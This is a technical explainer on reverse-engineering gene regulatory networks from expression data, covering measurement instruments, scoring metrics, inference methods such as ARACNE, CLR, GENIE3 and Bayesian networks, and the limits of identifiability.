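# Reverse-engineering gene regulatory networks from high-throughput data

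## Genes, expression data and how an inferred network is scored

A gene regulatory network is the set of links through which some genes in a cell raise or lower the activity of others. Since the late 1990s, biologists have been able to measure the activity of thousands of genes at once, and many statistical methods use these measurements to infer the links that may have produced them. Biologists call this network inference, or reverse engineering. They now have far more data than they started with, but Maizels and Briscoe (2026), in *Gene regulatory networks*, still complain of inferred networks that are "hairballs" of correlation and explain little about what causes what. Researchers who record the activity inside a trained neural network and try to work out its mechanism face a similar problem.

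### Genes that control genes

A gene is a stretch of DNA. To use it, the cell copies it into a short-lived molecule called messenger RNA (mRNA) and, in most cases, builds a protein from the copy. Some proteins, called transcription factors, bind to DNA and change how fast the cell copies particular genes, called their targets. An edge in the network is a claim that a particular transcription factor directly regulates a particular target.

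The textbook example is the *lacI* gene of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. It encodes a protein, LacI, that sits on the DNA in front of a group of genes for importing and digesting lactose and keeps the cell from copying them. When lactose is present, a slightly altered form of the sugar binds to LacI, LacI comes off the DNA, and the cell can start making the proteins it needs to digest the lactose.

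### What the instruments record

Expression data are measured amounts of mRNA. The microarray, in use since 1995, was the first instrument to supply them in bulk. It is a slide carrying thousands of probes, each a fragment of DNA that matches one gene. The experimenter converts the mRNA in a sample back into DNA with a fluorescent label and lets it stick to the matching probes. The brightness of each probe then gives a relative measure of how much mRNA that gene had produced. A microarray covers only the genes its probes were designed to match. RNA sequencing removes that restriction because it reads the RNA molecules themselves. In *Transcriptomics technologies*, Lowe, Shirley and colleagues (2017) describe the result of either method as a snapshot in time.

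Both instruments normally work on "bulk" samples, in which many cells are ground up together. A bulk measurement cannot distinguish a tissue in which every cell has a gene half on from one in which half the cells have it fully on. Single-cell RNA sequencing can, because it links each mRNA reading to the cell it came from, but its data are patchy. *Recent advances in exploring transcriptional regulatory landscape of crops* reports that current single-cell methods often detect fewer than 5,000 genes in any one cell, so a zero may mean that the gene was off or that the instrument failed to detect it.

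In a CRISPR knockdown screen, the experimenter intervenes by giving each cell a short guide RNA, which steers a CRISPR protein to one chosen gene and reduces that gene's expression. In Perturb-seq, one version of this screen, a barcode identifies the guide, and single-cell sequencing reads the barcode together with the rest of the cell's mRNA. According to *CRISPRing through time*, the first study of this kind targeted 24 transcription factors. A decade later, *Genome-scale mapping of variant, enhancer and gene function* (2026) reports a screen in human T cells, a type of immune cell, that targeted 7,664 genes and sequenced 2.6 million cells. About 79% of the guides significantly reduced the expression of their target gene.

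None of these instruments measures protein activity. A transcription factor acts as a protein, and its activity can change while its mRNA level stays the same. For example, the cell makes LacI all the time, and lactose disables the finished protein. Other techniques measure proteins or the places where they bind to DNA, but Emmert-Streib, Glazko and colleagues noted in *Statistical Inference and Reverse Engineering of Gene Regulatory Networks* (2012) that expression data predominated in the field. Estimating protein activity from expression data requires a further model.

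### The table that goes in

Whichever instrument is used, the resulting data form a table with one row per gene and one column per sample or cell. The small example below uses invented numbers, and its columns are the sugars the bacteria grew on. The genes *lacZ* and *lacY* belong to the group that LacI blocks.

| Gene | Glucose | Lactose | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *lacI* | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
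| *lacZ* | 2 | 190 | 6 | 2 |
| *lacY* | 1 | 95 | 3 | 1 |

The rows for *lacZ* and *lacY* rise and fall together, although neither gene controls the other. The row for *lacI*, which controls both, hardly changes. An analyst who looked for rows that vary together would draw a false edge between *lacZ* and *lacY* and miss the true edges from *lacI* to each of them. This is a deliberately difficult case. Many transcription factors do become more abundant when they become more active, and inference from expression data depends on this because it assumes that a transcription factor's mRNA tends to correlate with the mRNA of its targets.

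Real tables are larger, but they have many more genes than samples, which makes inference harder. Marbach, Costello and colleagues compiled such tables for DREAM, a series of public contests in network inference (*Wisdom of crowds for robust gene network inference*, 2012). The *E. coli* table had 4,297 genes and 805 microarrays, and the yeast table had 5,667 genes and 536 microarrays.

How the columns were produced matters a good deal. Observational data are measurements of a system on which the analyst has not intervened, while a perturbation is a deliberate change to one part of the system, such as deleting a gene or reducing its expression. Large microarray collections fall between the two. Their samples include bacteria exposed to antibiotics or grown in different media, which are interventions on the cell, but nobody can say in advance which genes these treatments affect first. Few arrays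 in the DREAM collection measured deliberate changes to a known transcription factor (67 for *E. coli* and three for yeast).

In observational data alone, a correlation between genes A and B could mean that A regulates B, that B regulates A, or that something unmeasured drives both. A perturbation can distinguish between these explanations. If the experimenter turns A down and B changes, B lies somewhere downstream of A, provided the perturbation had no off-target effects. Maizels and Briscoe note that biologists built the original gene regulatory networks through successive interventions, and turned to statistical inference because that approach seemed infeasible for networks of genomic size.

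### Direct links and four small patterns

"Somewhere downstream" is still weaker than an edge. Regulation is direct when the transcription factor itself acts on the DNA that controls the target. It is indirect when A regulates B and B in turn regulates C, so that a change in A reaches C only through B. A knockdown of A will alter C in both cases. Most of the difficulty in network inference shows up already in groups of three genes, and four patterns recur throughout the literature:

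- In a cascade, A regulates B and B regulates C (A → B → C). All three vary together, which invites a false shortcut from A to C.
- In a fan-out, A regulates both B and C. The two targets vary together, which invites a false edge between them. LacI with *lacZ* and *lacY* is a fan-out.
- In a fan-in, A and B both regulate C. Since C depends on the two jointly, it may follow neither of them closely, and both true edges can look weak. The lactose genes are an example here too: besides LacI, they answer to an activator protein that works only when glucose is scarce.
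- In a feed-forward loop, A regulates B, B regulates C, and A also regulates C directly.

In *Revealing strengths and weaknesses of methods for gene network inference*, Marbach, Prill and colleagues (2010) named the first three mistakes the cascade error, the fan-out error and the fan-in error. The feed-forward loop is hard to infer because it differs from the cascade only by the edge A → C, which a careful analyst would want to remove from a cascade. A method that readily removes such shortcuts will therefore tend to lose true edges in feed-forward loops, while one that rarely removes them will include false edges in cascades.

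(Texts on causal inference call the cascade a chain, the fan-out a fork and the fan-in a collider.)

### The ranked list that comes out

An inference method gives every candidate edge a confidence score and ranks the edges from highest to lowest. A network of N genes has N(N − 1) possible directed edges, excluding self-regulation, so 100 genes allow 9,900. Knowing which genes encode transcription factors shortens the list, since only those can be regulators. The DREAM data for *E. coli* include 296 likely transcription factors, which still leaves about 1.27 million pairs.

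To score the list, someone needs a gold standard, a set of edges to treat as true. A cut-off at any point then splits the candidates into predicted and not predicted, and three fractions follow:

- precision = true edges predicted / all edges predicted
- recall = true edges predicted / all true edges
- false-positive rate = false edges predicted / all false edges

In the 2010 study by Marbach and colleagues, seven of the best team's first ten predictions for one ten-gene test network were true edges, a precision of 0.7. Ten genes is a very small network, however, and results differ when true edges are rare.

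When true edges are rare, a method can catch most of them at a seemingly low false-positive rate and still be wrong in most of its predictions. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 candidate edges are true, and a method catches 80% of the true edges at a false-positive rate of 10%. It returns 800 true edges and 9,900 of the 99,000 false ones, so its precision is 800 / 10,700, or about 7.5%.

Since any single cut-off is arbitrary, most studies summarise the whole list by an area under a curve. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the cut-off moves down the list, and the area under it is the AUROC. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, and its area is the AUPR. Both areas are determined by averages over the positions of the true edges in the list. The AUPR is the average precision at those positions, and the AUROC is one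 minus the average false-positive rate there. This follows from a theorem in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024).

Random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5 for any network. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) explain in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that random guessing has an AUPR equal to the share of candidates that are true, which is 0.01 in the example. The table below compares the method just described (method A, assuming a random order on either side of the cut-off) with an imaginary method B, which ranks 200 true edges in its first 400 places and orders the rest at random.

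| | AUROC | AUPR | True edges in first 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.85 | 0.064 | about 30 |
| Method B | 0.60 | 0.115 | 200 |
| Random guessing | 0.50 | 0.010 | about 4 |

A has a much higher AUROC than B, but B has the higher AUPR. A biologist with the budget to test 400 edges should clearly use B's list. AUROC overstates A's usefulness because the false-positive rate divides A's errors by the very large number of false candidates, so 9,900 mistakes give a rate of only 10%.

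AUPR is not necessarily the better measure when true cases are rare. McDermott and colleagues found 424 papers that claim it is, and argue that the claim is wrong. In their analysis, AUROC gives the same credit for correcting a mistake anywhere in the list, while AUPR gives more credit near the top, so the choice depends on what the list is for. Someone who minds a missed edge much more than a false one has reason to prefer AUROC. AUPR suits cases where only the top candidates go on to costly experiments, such as their example of choosing molecules for drug trials. Gene networks seem to me to be the same kind of case, because laboratories cannot check predicted edges by the tens of thousands.

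The AUPR expected by chance depends on the share of candidate edges that are true, so a score of 0.06 may be six times better than chance on one gold standard and no better than chance on another. Gold standards for living cells are also incomplete. For *E. coli*, the free-living organism whose regulatory network is best known, Marbach and colleagues had 2,066 well-supported edges in 2012. They left genes with no known regulation out of the scoring and counted every other unlisted pair as false. Correct but unconfirmed predictions among the scored genes therefore counted as mistakes, so the measured precision was probably somewhat too low.

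Emmert-Streib and colleagues raise a different objection to both areas. A single number for a whole network makes sense only if all its edges are about equally easy to find, and the three-gene patterns above give good reason to doubt that they are.

### Why microarrays made the problem attractive

Jacques Monod and François Jacob showed in the early 1960s that some genes exist to control others. For decades afterwards, biologists established such links slowly, one at a time. Marbach and colleagues give the example of p53, a gene that suppresses tumours. Biologists took more than ten years after discovering it to find that it forms a feedback loop with MDM2, the protein that regulates it. Microarrays made it possible to measure the expression of thousands of genes in a single experiment, which raised the prospect of an algorithm that could infer the network from the data.

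Knowing a cell's gene regulatory network would help explain how a healthy cell keeps itself running and what goes wrong in complex diseases. It might also help biologists choose which transcription factors to switch on to turn one type of cell into another. *Computational blueprints for cell fate programming* (2026) describes programs, such as CellNet and Mogrify, that rank transcription factors for this purpose. These possible uses drew researchers to the problem, and by the time of the 2010 study, the number of published inference methods had been doubling every two years.

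## How the inference methods work

Most of these methods are variations on a few ideas, and a network of three genes is enough to show how they differ. In the example cascade A → B → C, B equals 0.8 times A plus random noise, and C equals 0.8 times B plus random noise. The noise is scaled so that every gene has a variance of 1, which means neighbouring genes correlate at 0.8. An analyst with only the expression table wants to recover the edges A–B and B–C and no others.

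### Correlation and partial correlation

The simplest method computes the correlation between every pair of genes and draws an edge wherever its absolute value passes a threshold. Analysts can set the threshold by shuffling the data, which shows how large a correlation arises by chance. But if genes A and C are linked only through B, and each correlates with B at 0.8, then A and C correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. This is far more than chance produces in a table of a few hundred samples, so the method draws a false edge between them. A threshold of 0.7 would exclude this edge, along with every true edge weaker than 0.7. Correlation also doesn't show which gene regulates the other. Emmert-Streib and colleagues point out that biologists who build such "co-expression networks" mostly use them to explore gene function, and don't interpret the edges as regulation.

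Partial correlation deals with the cascade directly. It is the correlation that remains between two genes after the analyst subtracts from each the part that a third gene predicts:

r(A,C | B) = [r(A,C) − r(A,B) · r(B,C)] / √{[1 − r(A,B)²] · [1 − r(B,C)²]}

For A and C the numerator is 0.64 − 0.64, so the partial correlation given B is zero and the false edge disappears. The partial correlation of A and B given C is 0.62, so that edge stays, and so does B–C.

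In a real dataset, the partial correlation between two genes controls for all the other genes rather than a single third gene. A graphical Gaussian model assumes that expression levels follow a joint normal distribution, which implies that all the relationships are linear. It obtains every partial correlation at once by inverting the matrix of covariances between genes. When there are fewer samples than genes, as is usual, that matrix has no inverse, and the analyst has to estimate a substitute. Alternatively, the analyst can condition on only a few genes at a time. Emmert-Streib and colleagues describe a program that starts with every pair of genes connected and deletes the connections between pairs with zero correlation. It then deletes those between pairs whose correlation vanishes when conditioned on some other gene, and repeats this step with sets of two and then three genes.

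Partial correlation typically goes wrong in a fan-in, where two genes regulate a third. Suppose A and B are independent and both raise C, each correlating with it at 0.6. A and B have zero correlation, but their partial correlation given C is −0.56, because among samples with the same level of C, A tends to be high when B is low. A method that conditions on all other genes therefore connects the two regulators. The stepwise program avoids this mistake because it removes the link between A and B before conditioning on anything.

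Partial correlation also depends on measuring B accurately. If the measured level of B correlates with its true level at 0.9, the partial correlation of A and C in the cascade rises from zero to 0.25. The regulator is a protein, but the instrument measures mRNA, so 0.9 is probably too high for many genes.

### Mutual information: ARACNE and CLR

Correlation can be zero for two genes that clearly depend on each other, for instance if a target is active only at middling levels of its regulator. Mutual information picks up dependence of any shape:

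I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) · ln[ p(x,y) / (p(x) · p(y)) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of expression levels, and the mutual information is zero only if X and Y are independent. For normally distributed data it reduces to −½ ln(1 − r²), which *Inferring the conservative causal core of gene regulatory networks* (Altay and Emmert-Streib, 2010) uses as a fast estimate. In the cascade, this formula gives 0.51 nats for each pair of neighbours and 0.26 nats for A and C. The relevance network, the earliest method of this kind, only applies a threshold to these values, so it produces the same error as correlation.

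ARACNE adds a rule for removing indirect edges. The rule comes from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If A and C interact only through B, then A and C cannot share more information than either of them shares with B:

I(A;C) ≤ min[ I(A;B), I(B;C) ]

*ARACNE* (Margolin, Nemenman and colleagues) turns this into a procedure. It estimates the mutual information of every pair of genes and drops pairs whose value is no higher than in shuffled data. It then checks every group of three genes in which all three edges remain, and marks the weakest edge for deletion. In the cascade, that edge is A–C. Margolin and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the network exactly if the network is a tree (no loops), genes interact only in pairs, and the estimates contain no error.

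The rule is fairly robust because it uses only the order of the three values. In the noisy version of the cascade, where partial correlation went wrong, the information between B and its neighbours drops from 0.51 to 0.37. This is still more than 0.26, so ARACNE still deletes the correct edge.

Unfortunately, the inequality works in only one direction. An indirect edge must be the weakest of the three, but the weakest edge need not be indirect. Turn the cascade into a feed-forward loop by giving A a direct effect of 0.3 on C, and set the effect of B on C to 0.6:

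| Pair | Cascade: correlation | Partial | Mutual information | Loop: correlation | Partial | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| B–C | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| A–C | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

All three edges of the loop are real, but ARACNE deletes A–C because 0.47 is the smallest value. Margolin and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm removes the weakest edge from every three-gene loop. As a partial remedy, they add a tolerance of up to 15%, so that ARACNE deletes an edge only if it is clearly weaker than the other two. With a 15% tolerance, ARACNE would keep A–C in this loop, because 0.47 is more than 85% of 0.51, and would still delete it in the cascade. If the direct effect were 0.2 instead of 0.3, ARACNE would delete A–C from the loop even with the tolerance.

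Margolin and colleagues list other cases where ARACNE fails. If a gene is on only when exactly one of two regulators is on, neither regulator alone shares any information with it, so ARACNE misses both. Genes whose proteins form one complex, such as the ribosome, can have expression levels more closely related to each other than to their transcription factor's, so ARACNE keeps false edges between them. ARACNE also doesn't identify which gene in a connected pair regulates the other.

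CLR (context likelihood of relatedness) starts from the same table of mutual informations but instead corrects for genes that share a little information with almost every other gene, perhaps because they follow the growth rate or because one laboratory processed its arrays differently. For each pair of genes i and j, Faith, Hayete and colleagues (2007), in *Large-Scale Mapping and Validation of Escherichia coli Transcriptional Regulation*, calculate how many standard deviations the mutual information lies above the background average for gene i, do the same for gene j, and combine the two z-scores as √(z_i² + z_j²).

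Suppose that gene C shares an average of 0.06 nats with other genes, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Relative to C's background, B–C then has a z-score of 9 and A–C has a z-score of 4. If C were one of the promiscuous genes, with an average of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.06, A–C would score only 1. CLR therefore removes the false edge A–C when the background is high, but the edge keeps a high score when the background is low, because CLR has no specific rule for cascades. For the same reason, it does not systematically break feed-forward loops.

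### Sparse regression

The methods so far score one pair at a time. Regression takes one target gene at a time and asks which transcription factors jointly predict it. The model for target g is a weighted sum of the expression levels of the candidate regulators, and a non-zero weight β counts as an edge. With hundreds of candidates and few samples, ordinary regression would give nearly all of them some weight. The Lasso prevents this with a penalty on the size of the weights:

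minimise Σ (x_g − Σ β_t x_t)² + λ Σ |β_t|

The first sum runs over samples and the others over transcription factors t. Because the penalty grows with the absolute value of each weight, many weights end up at exactly zero, and a larger λ leaves fewer regulators. The analyst can also vary λ from edge to edge. *Leveraging chromatin accessibility for transcriptional regulatory network inference* describes a version with a smaller penalty for edges that other evidence supports.

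In the cascade, B is the first regulator to enter the model for C. Once B has its full weight of 0.8, A explains nothing more about C and is left out. In the feed-forward loop, A still improves the fit after B is included, so it enters second unless the penalty is so heavy that only B is included. This matches what Marbach and colleagues found in DREAM5, the 2010 round of the DREAM contests, where sparse regression did relatively well on cascades and poorly on feed-forward loops, while correlation and mutual information recovered the loops best.

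The Lasso typically errs when two regulators have nearly the same expression profile. It tends to keep one and drop the other, and small random variations in the data can determine which. *Molecular mechanisms of system responses to novel stimuli are predictable* gives this as a reason to switch to the elastic net, which adds a penalty on squared weights to the Lasso so that correlated regulators can both keep some weight.

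*TIGRESS* (Haury, Mordelet and colleagues, 2012) deals with the same instability by resampling. It splits the samples at random into two halves, multiplies the levels of each transcription factor by random numbers, and runs a close relative of the Lasso that adds regulators one by one. It repeats this thousands of times and scores each edge by how often the regulator was among the first few chosen. In one example, a transcription factor came first in 57% of the runs and was among the first two in 81%. The researchers' preferred score averages these frequencies, which gives 0.69 if the method stops after two steps.

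Resampling does not eliminate the fan-out error. Haury and colleagues measured how far apart the genes in TIGRESS's false *E. coli* edges were in the known network. Far more pairs than expected by chance were two steps apart, and most of those were siblings, two genes under the same regulator. Some of these edges may be real and undiscovered. But the expression levels of two siblings can also be more linearly related to each other than to their regulator's, and a linear model then ranks the sibling above the regulator.

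### Random forests

GENIE3 also predicts each target from its candidate regulators, but uses a large set of decision trees instead of the weighted sum. In *Inferring Regulatory Networks from Expression Data Using Tree-Based Methods*, Huynh-Thu, Irrthum and colleagues (2010) assume only that a gene's expression is a function of its direct regulators' expression, plus noise. The function can be nonlinear, and regulators can act in combination.

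A tree splits the samples in two by a test such as "is B above 3?", then splits each part again, and so on. At each split, the algorithm chooses the test that most reduces the variation in the target's level, and credits the reduction to the gene in the test. Suppose the target, C, has levels 1, 1, 5 and 5 in four samples. The sum of squared deviations from the mean is 16. A test on B that separates the two low samples from the two high ones reduces the sum to zero, so B is credited with 16. A test on A that puts one high sample on the wrong side reduces it to 10.7, so A would be credited with only 5.3. Huynh-Thu and colleagues grow 1,000 trees per target, each on a random resample of the data and usually with a random subset of regulators to choose from at each split. They score each edge by averaging the regulator's credit over the trees.

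In the cascade, B gets most of the points for predicting C. A still gets some, because it is the best substitute whenever the random subset leaves out B. The false edge from A to C therefore ranks lower but does not disappear.

GENIE3 gives directions because it scores A as a predictor of B separately from B as a predictor of A, but how far to trust them is less clear. The points for one target add up to roughly its total variance, which Huynh-Thu and colleagues set to 1 for every gene. When the target is B, its two neighbours A and C predict it equally well, so they get about 0.5 each. When the target is A, B gets well over half. GENIE3 therefore ranks B → A above the true edge A → B. A transcription factor with many targets has the opposite effect, since most of each target's points go to the regulator, while the regulator's points are spread over all its targets. This may partly explain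 why GENIE3 got the direction wrong for only 20–28% of true edges on simulated networks of 100 genes.

GENIE3 typically makes fan-in errors, meaning that it misses regulators of genes that have several. In the simulated network it predicted best, it ranked the right regulator first for about two thirds of the genes that had only one, but it had trouble finding any of the regulators of genes with three or more. Researchers have nevertheless kept using GENIE3 for a long time. *From binding to networks*, a 2026 review, describes how researchers applied it to 850 RNA-sequencing samples to predict 79 targets of a transcription factor that controls ageing in wheat.

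### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network describes all the genes with a single model. It consists of arrows between genes, without cycles, and a rule that gives the probability of each gene's level once the levels of its direct regulators are known. For the cascade, the joint probability factorises as

P(A,B,C) = P(A) · P(B | A) · P(C | B)

Nir Friedman and colleagues were among the first to apply Bayesian networks to expression data, in 2000. The usual procedure scores each candidate network, rewarding a good fit to the data and penalising extra arrows, and searches for the network with the best score.

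One common score takes the logarithm of the likelihood and subtracts ½ ln n for each parameter, where n is the number of samples. With 100 samples, each extra arrow costs 2.3. In the cascade, an arrow from A to C improves the fit only by accident, and rarely by that much, so the best network leaves it out. In the feed-forward loop with a direct effect of 0.3, the arrow improves the logarithm of the likelihood by about 5.8 and stays. With a direct effect of 0.2 it gains only about 1.7, and the method would lose the true edge more often than not. More samples would bring it back, which is an advantage over ARACNE's rule. (Several different sets of arrows can have exactly the same score, a difficulty that belongs to the theory of what such data can determine.)

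Ten genes can form about 4 × 10¹⁸ networks without cycles, and finding the best one is NP-hard, so no known efficient method always succeeds. Programs therefore start from some network, change one arrow at a time as long as the score improves, and then start again from a different network. When Faith and colleagues tried the public software on the whole *E. coli* genome, some programs crashed and the rest had produced no results after several weeks. They had to write their own version, which allowed each gene at most two regulators.

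Standard Bayesian networks also don't allow cycles, so they can't represent the many feedback loops in real gene networks. Dynamic Bayesian networks can represent feedback by letting a gene at one time point influence genes at the next, but they require time-series data.

### Differential equations and time series

Time series can also help with direction, since a cause should move before its effect. The Inferelator of Bonneau, Reiss and colleagues (2006), in *The Inferelator*, models how fast each gene's mRNA changes:

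τ · dy/dt = −y + Σ β_j z_j

Here y is the level of the target, τ is a time constant for how quickly it responds, and each z is either the level of one regulator or the lower of two regulators' levels, which allows for genes that need both at once. A cap keeps the sum within realistic limits. For samples in a time series, the change between two successive measurements replaces dy/dt. For steady-state samples, dy/dt is zero and y equals the sum. Bonneau and colleagues can therefore fit both kinds of sample in a single regression, with a Lasso penalty to limit the number of regulators.

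When A switches from 0 to 1 in a cascade where every gene has a time constant of ten minutes, B starts to rise at once. C does not, because B is still at zero, and this delay is evidence that A has no direct effect on C. After ten minutes B has reached 0.63 and C 0.26, and after 50 minutes they have reached 0.99 and 0.96. An experimenter who measured only at the start and after 50 minutes would see that both genes had risen but could not tell which rose first. Bonneau and colleagues make the same point about their own data, in which the interval between samples ranged from one minute to four hours.

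*Inference of Genetic Networks from Pseudo Time Series* (2026) shows that GENIE3, a random forest method, is the steady-state case of a general differential equation. Greenfield, Madar and colleagues (2010), in *DREAM4*, apply mutual information to time series using a form of CLR that relates the level of a regulator to the later change in a target, so the two directions between a pair of genes have different scores. Madar, Greenfield and colleagues (2010), in *DREAM3*, write that mutual information handles large networks better, while explicit equations can predict how the cell will behave.

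### Scores from knockouts

If someone has deleted each gene in turn, a much simpler calculation is available. Greenfield and colleagues score the edge from j to i by how unusual the level of i becomes without j:

z = (level of i with j knocked out − normal level of i) / standard deviation of i

The method estimates each gene's normal expression level as its median across the unaltered samples and all the knockouts. This assumes that most genes have few regulators, so most knockouts don't change a given gene's level.

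Suppose each knockout in the cascade lowers its gene by one unit. Knocking out A lowers B by 0.8 and C by 0.64. Knocking out B lowers C by 0.8 and does not change A, and knocking out C changes neither of the others. These results show the direction of every true edge, which none of the methods for samples at rest could do reliably. But the false edge from A to C reappears, with a score not far below those of the true edges. The effect sizes could reveal that it is false, since the path through B would produce the same 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8). In the feed-forward loop, knocking out A lowers C by 0.78, and the path through B accounts for only 0.48 of that. This comparison requires linear effects and precise measurements, and the z-score alone does not include it.

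Greenfield and colleagues also note that the method needs a knockout of every regulator, and that it works badly for regulators the cell hardly expresses under normal conditions, because removing them changes little.

### The first demonstrations on real data

Margolin and colleagues ran ARACNE on about 340 expression profiles of human B cells, a type of immune cell, and obtained a network of about 129,000 edges. They checked it against the known targets of c-MYC, a much-studied transcription factor involved in cancer. Of the 56 genes that ARACNE linked directly to c-MYC, 29 (52%) were known targets, compared with 11% expected among random genes and 19% among genes two steps away. This is good evidence that the c-MYC edges were informative but weak evidence about the whole network, because those 56 edges are about one in 2,300 of the total, and c-MYC was one of the largest hubs and had an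 unusually long list of known targets. The comparison with relevance networks and Bayesian networks used simulated data, so it is hard to tell how much the triangle rule contributed to the B-cell results.

Faith and colleagues criticised the practice of verifying a few hand-picked edges, because the researchers' biological intuition may be part of the reason for the success. They ran CLR on 445 *E. coli* microarrays and compared its predictions with 3,216 known edges from RegulonDB, a database of published experiments. At the threshold where 60% of the checkable predictions were correct, CLR predicted 1,079 edges. Of these, 338 were between genes that the database covered, and about 200 of those were correct, or roughly 6% of the known edges. They then used chromatin immunoprecipitation, which shows where a protein sits on the DNA, to test about 30 of the highest-scoring groups of targets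 for each of three transcription factors. The experiments confirmed 21 new edges, and the share of correct predictions agreed well with the estimate from the database.

This was a much better test than the one with c-MYC, though CLR's inventors still ran it. They tried several variants of each method and reported the one that best matched the known edges. The results also depended heavily on which experiments the collection included. CLR found nearly all the targets of a regulator called Lrp when the collection included samples grown in minimal medium, but none when those samples were left out. But 60 well-chosen arrays gave almost as good a network as all 445.

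Huynh-Thu and colleagues found that their method, GENIE3, performed about as well as CLR when given the list of *E. coli* transcription factors. When they withheld the list and let any gene be a regulator, GENIE3's precision never exceeded 6%, even at the top of the ranking. Much of its apparent success in *E. coli* therefore came from knowing in advance which genes could be regulators.

Bonneau and colleagues used the Inferelator to infer 1,431 regulatory influences from 268 microarrays of *Halobacterium*, a salt-loving microbe. The model predicted expression in 24 new experiments about as accurately as in the old ones, with a typical error of 0.37 on a scale where always guessing the average would give about 1. This accuracy is impressive, but it is weaker evidence for the individual edges. When they allowed only one regulator for each group of genes, the error on the new data rose only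 to 0.43, so a model can predict well with most of its regulators missing. The Inferelator had also identified a protein called SirR as an activator of three metal-transport genes, because their levels rose and fell together. But in a follow-up experiment, deleting *sirR* in the presence of manganese made the three genes more active. Bonneau and colleagues counted this as a partial success because the link was real, and noted that a related protein can both activate and repress genes. They called their network a "first approximation" whose edges might be indirect.

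Settings tuned on simulated data may also fail to improve results on a real organism. Haury and colleagues optimised the settings of TIGRESS on a simulated network and raised its AUPR from 0.301 to 0.320. With the same settings, the AUPR for *E. coli* fell from 0.069 to 0.066. They found much better settings for *E. coli* only by scoring the results against the known edges, which someone studying a new organism does not have.

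New methods also tended to win in their inventors' own comparisons. ARACNE beat relevance networks and Bayesian networks in tests by Margolin and colleagues, and CLR beat ARACNE in tests by Faith and colleagues. Altay and Emmert-Streib then introduced C3NET, which lets each gene contribute only its strongest edge, and reported that it beat both ARACNE and CLR. On their simulated data, they set each method's threshold to give the best match with the true network. These results don't imply bad faith, since people tend to understand their own method best and choose data that suit it. But in DREAM5, where the organisers withheld the answers, several competing teams did substantially better than standard versions of both ARACNE and CLR.

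## What theory says expression data can determine

An inference method can fail because it has too few samples, as when a Bayesian network misses a weak edge, and more of the same data would then help. It can also fail because several networks produce exactly the same data, and then no number of samples can show which network is the true one. A network is identifiable from a given kind of data if, under stated assumptions, an unlimited amount of that data would determine it uniquely.

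### Three networks with the same correlations

In the cascade A → B → C, neighbouring genes correlate at 0.8, and A and C correlate at 0.64. The correlations stay the same if C regulates B and B regulates A, or if B regulates both A and C. With linear effects and normally distributed noise, the means and correlations contain all the information in the data, so these three networks are indistinguishable. Wang and Wang (2021), in *Inference on the structure of gene regulatory networks*, use these networks to show that an analyst can find which genes are linked without knowing which gene regulates which.

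Such networks are Markov equivalent, meaning they imply the same marginal and conditional independencies between genes. The fan-in A → B ← C is not equivalent to the other three, because A and C are uncorrelated until the analyst conditions on B. Two networks without cycles are Markov equivalent if they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same fan-ins whose two regulators are not linked to each other. Three genes can form 25 networks without cycles, which fall into 11 equivalence classes. The feed-forward loop is the worst case, because all six ways of directing its three links without making a cycle are equivalent.

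A single knockdown of B separates the three networks. If it lowers B by one unit, the other genes change as follows:

| Network | Change in A | Change in C |
|---|---|---|
| A → B → C | 0 | −0.8 |
| C → B → A | −0.8 | 0 |
| A ← B → C | −0.8 | −0.8 |

The experimenter still needs the observational data here. If A does not respond to the knockdown but correlates with B, then A must regulate B.

Even recovering the class requires assuming faithfulness, meaning that genes are independent only where the structure of the network makes them so. Suppose A raises B, B raises C, and A also directly lowers C by as much as it raises C through B. The two effects cancel, so A and C are uncorrelated. They become dependent once the analyst conditions on B, so the data look just like a fan-in at B, and the analyst wrongly concludes that C regulates B. Exact cancellation is unlikely, but with a few hundred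 samples, near-cancellation has the same effect.

Wang and Wang compared how much of a network 20 kinds of data can determine and found that intervention made more difference than any other feature. In their analysis, observational single-cell data determine part of the network if it has no cycles and faithfulness holds, but observational bulk data determine none of it, because random differences between cells average out and every sample is the same. Real bulk samples differ largely because of their growth conditions, which themselves affect expression.

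### Hidden causes and measurement noise

So far, the table has included every relevant quantity. Suppose instead that A and C do not affect each other, but an unmeasured cause, called a confounder, drives both and correlates with each at 0.8. A and C then correlate at 0.64, and because no measured gene accounts for this correlation, the analyst draws a false edge between them. The confounder could be a nutrient or the growth rate, but in gene networks it is very often the activity of a protein, as with LacI.

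Cell type can also be a confounder. Wang and Wang note that two genes can be independent within each of two cell types but dependent in a mixture of them. For example, if both genes average 2 in one type and 6 in the other, with a standard deviation of 2 within each type, their correlation in an equal mixture is 0.5.

Knocking down A exposes a confounder, because C does not respond, but it does not expose a hidden intermediate. If nobody can measure or alter B in the cascade, A will appear to regulate C directly in every possible experiment. In yeast, for example, the Gal80 protein switches off the Gal4 protein by binding to it, and mRNA does not show this regulation. In *Experimental noise cutoff boosts inferability of transcriptional networks in large-scale gene-deletion studies*, Blum, Heramvand and colleagues (2018) inferred links among these genes from knockout data. They could identify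 major regulators and their targets, but the links differed from the known mechanism. They advise against interpreting networks inferred from mRNA as gene regulatory networks.

Measurement noise has a similar effect, since a noisy reading leaves part of the true level of B hidden. The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variance that reflects real differences. If the reliability of B is ρ and A and C are measured perfectly, the partial correlation of A and C given B in the cascade is

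r(A,C | B) = 0.64 (1 − ρ) / (1 − 0.64 ρ)

As the reliability falls, the false edge gets stronger and the true edges get weaker:

| Reliability of B | False edge A–C | True edges A–B and B–C |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.32 |

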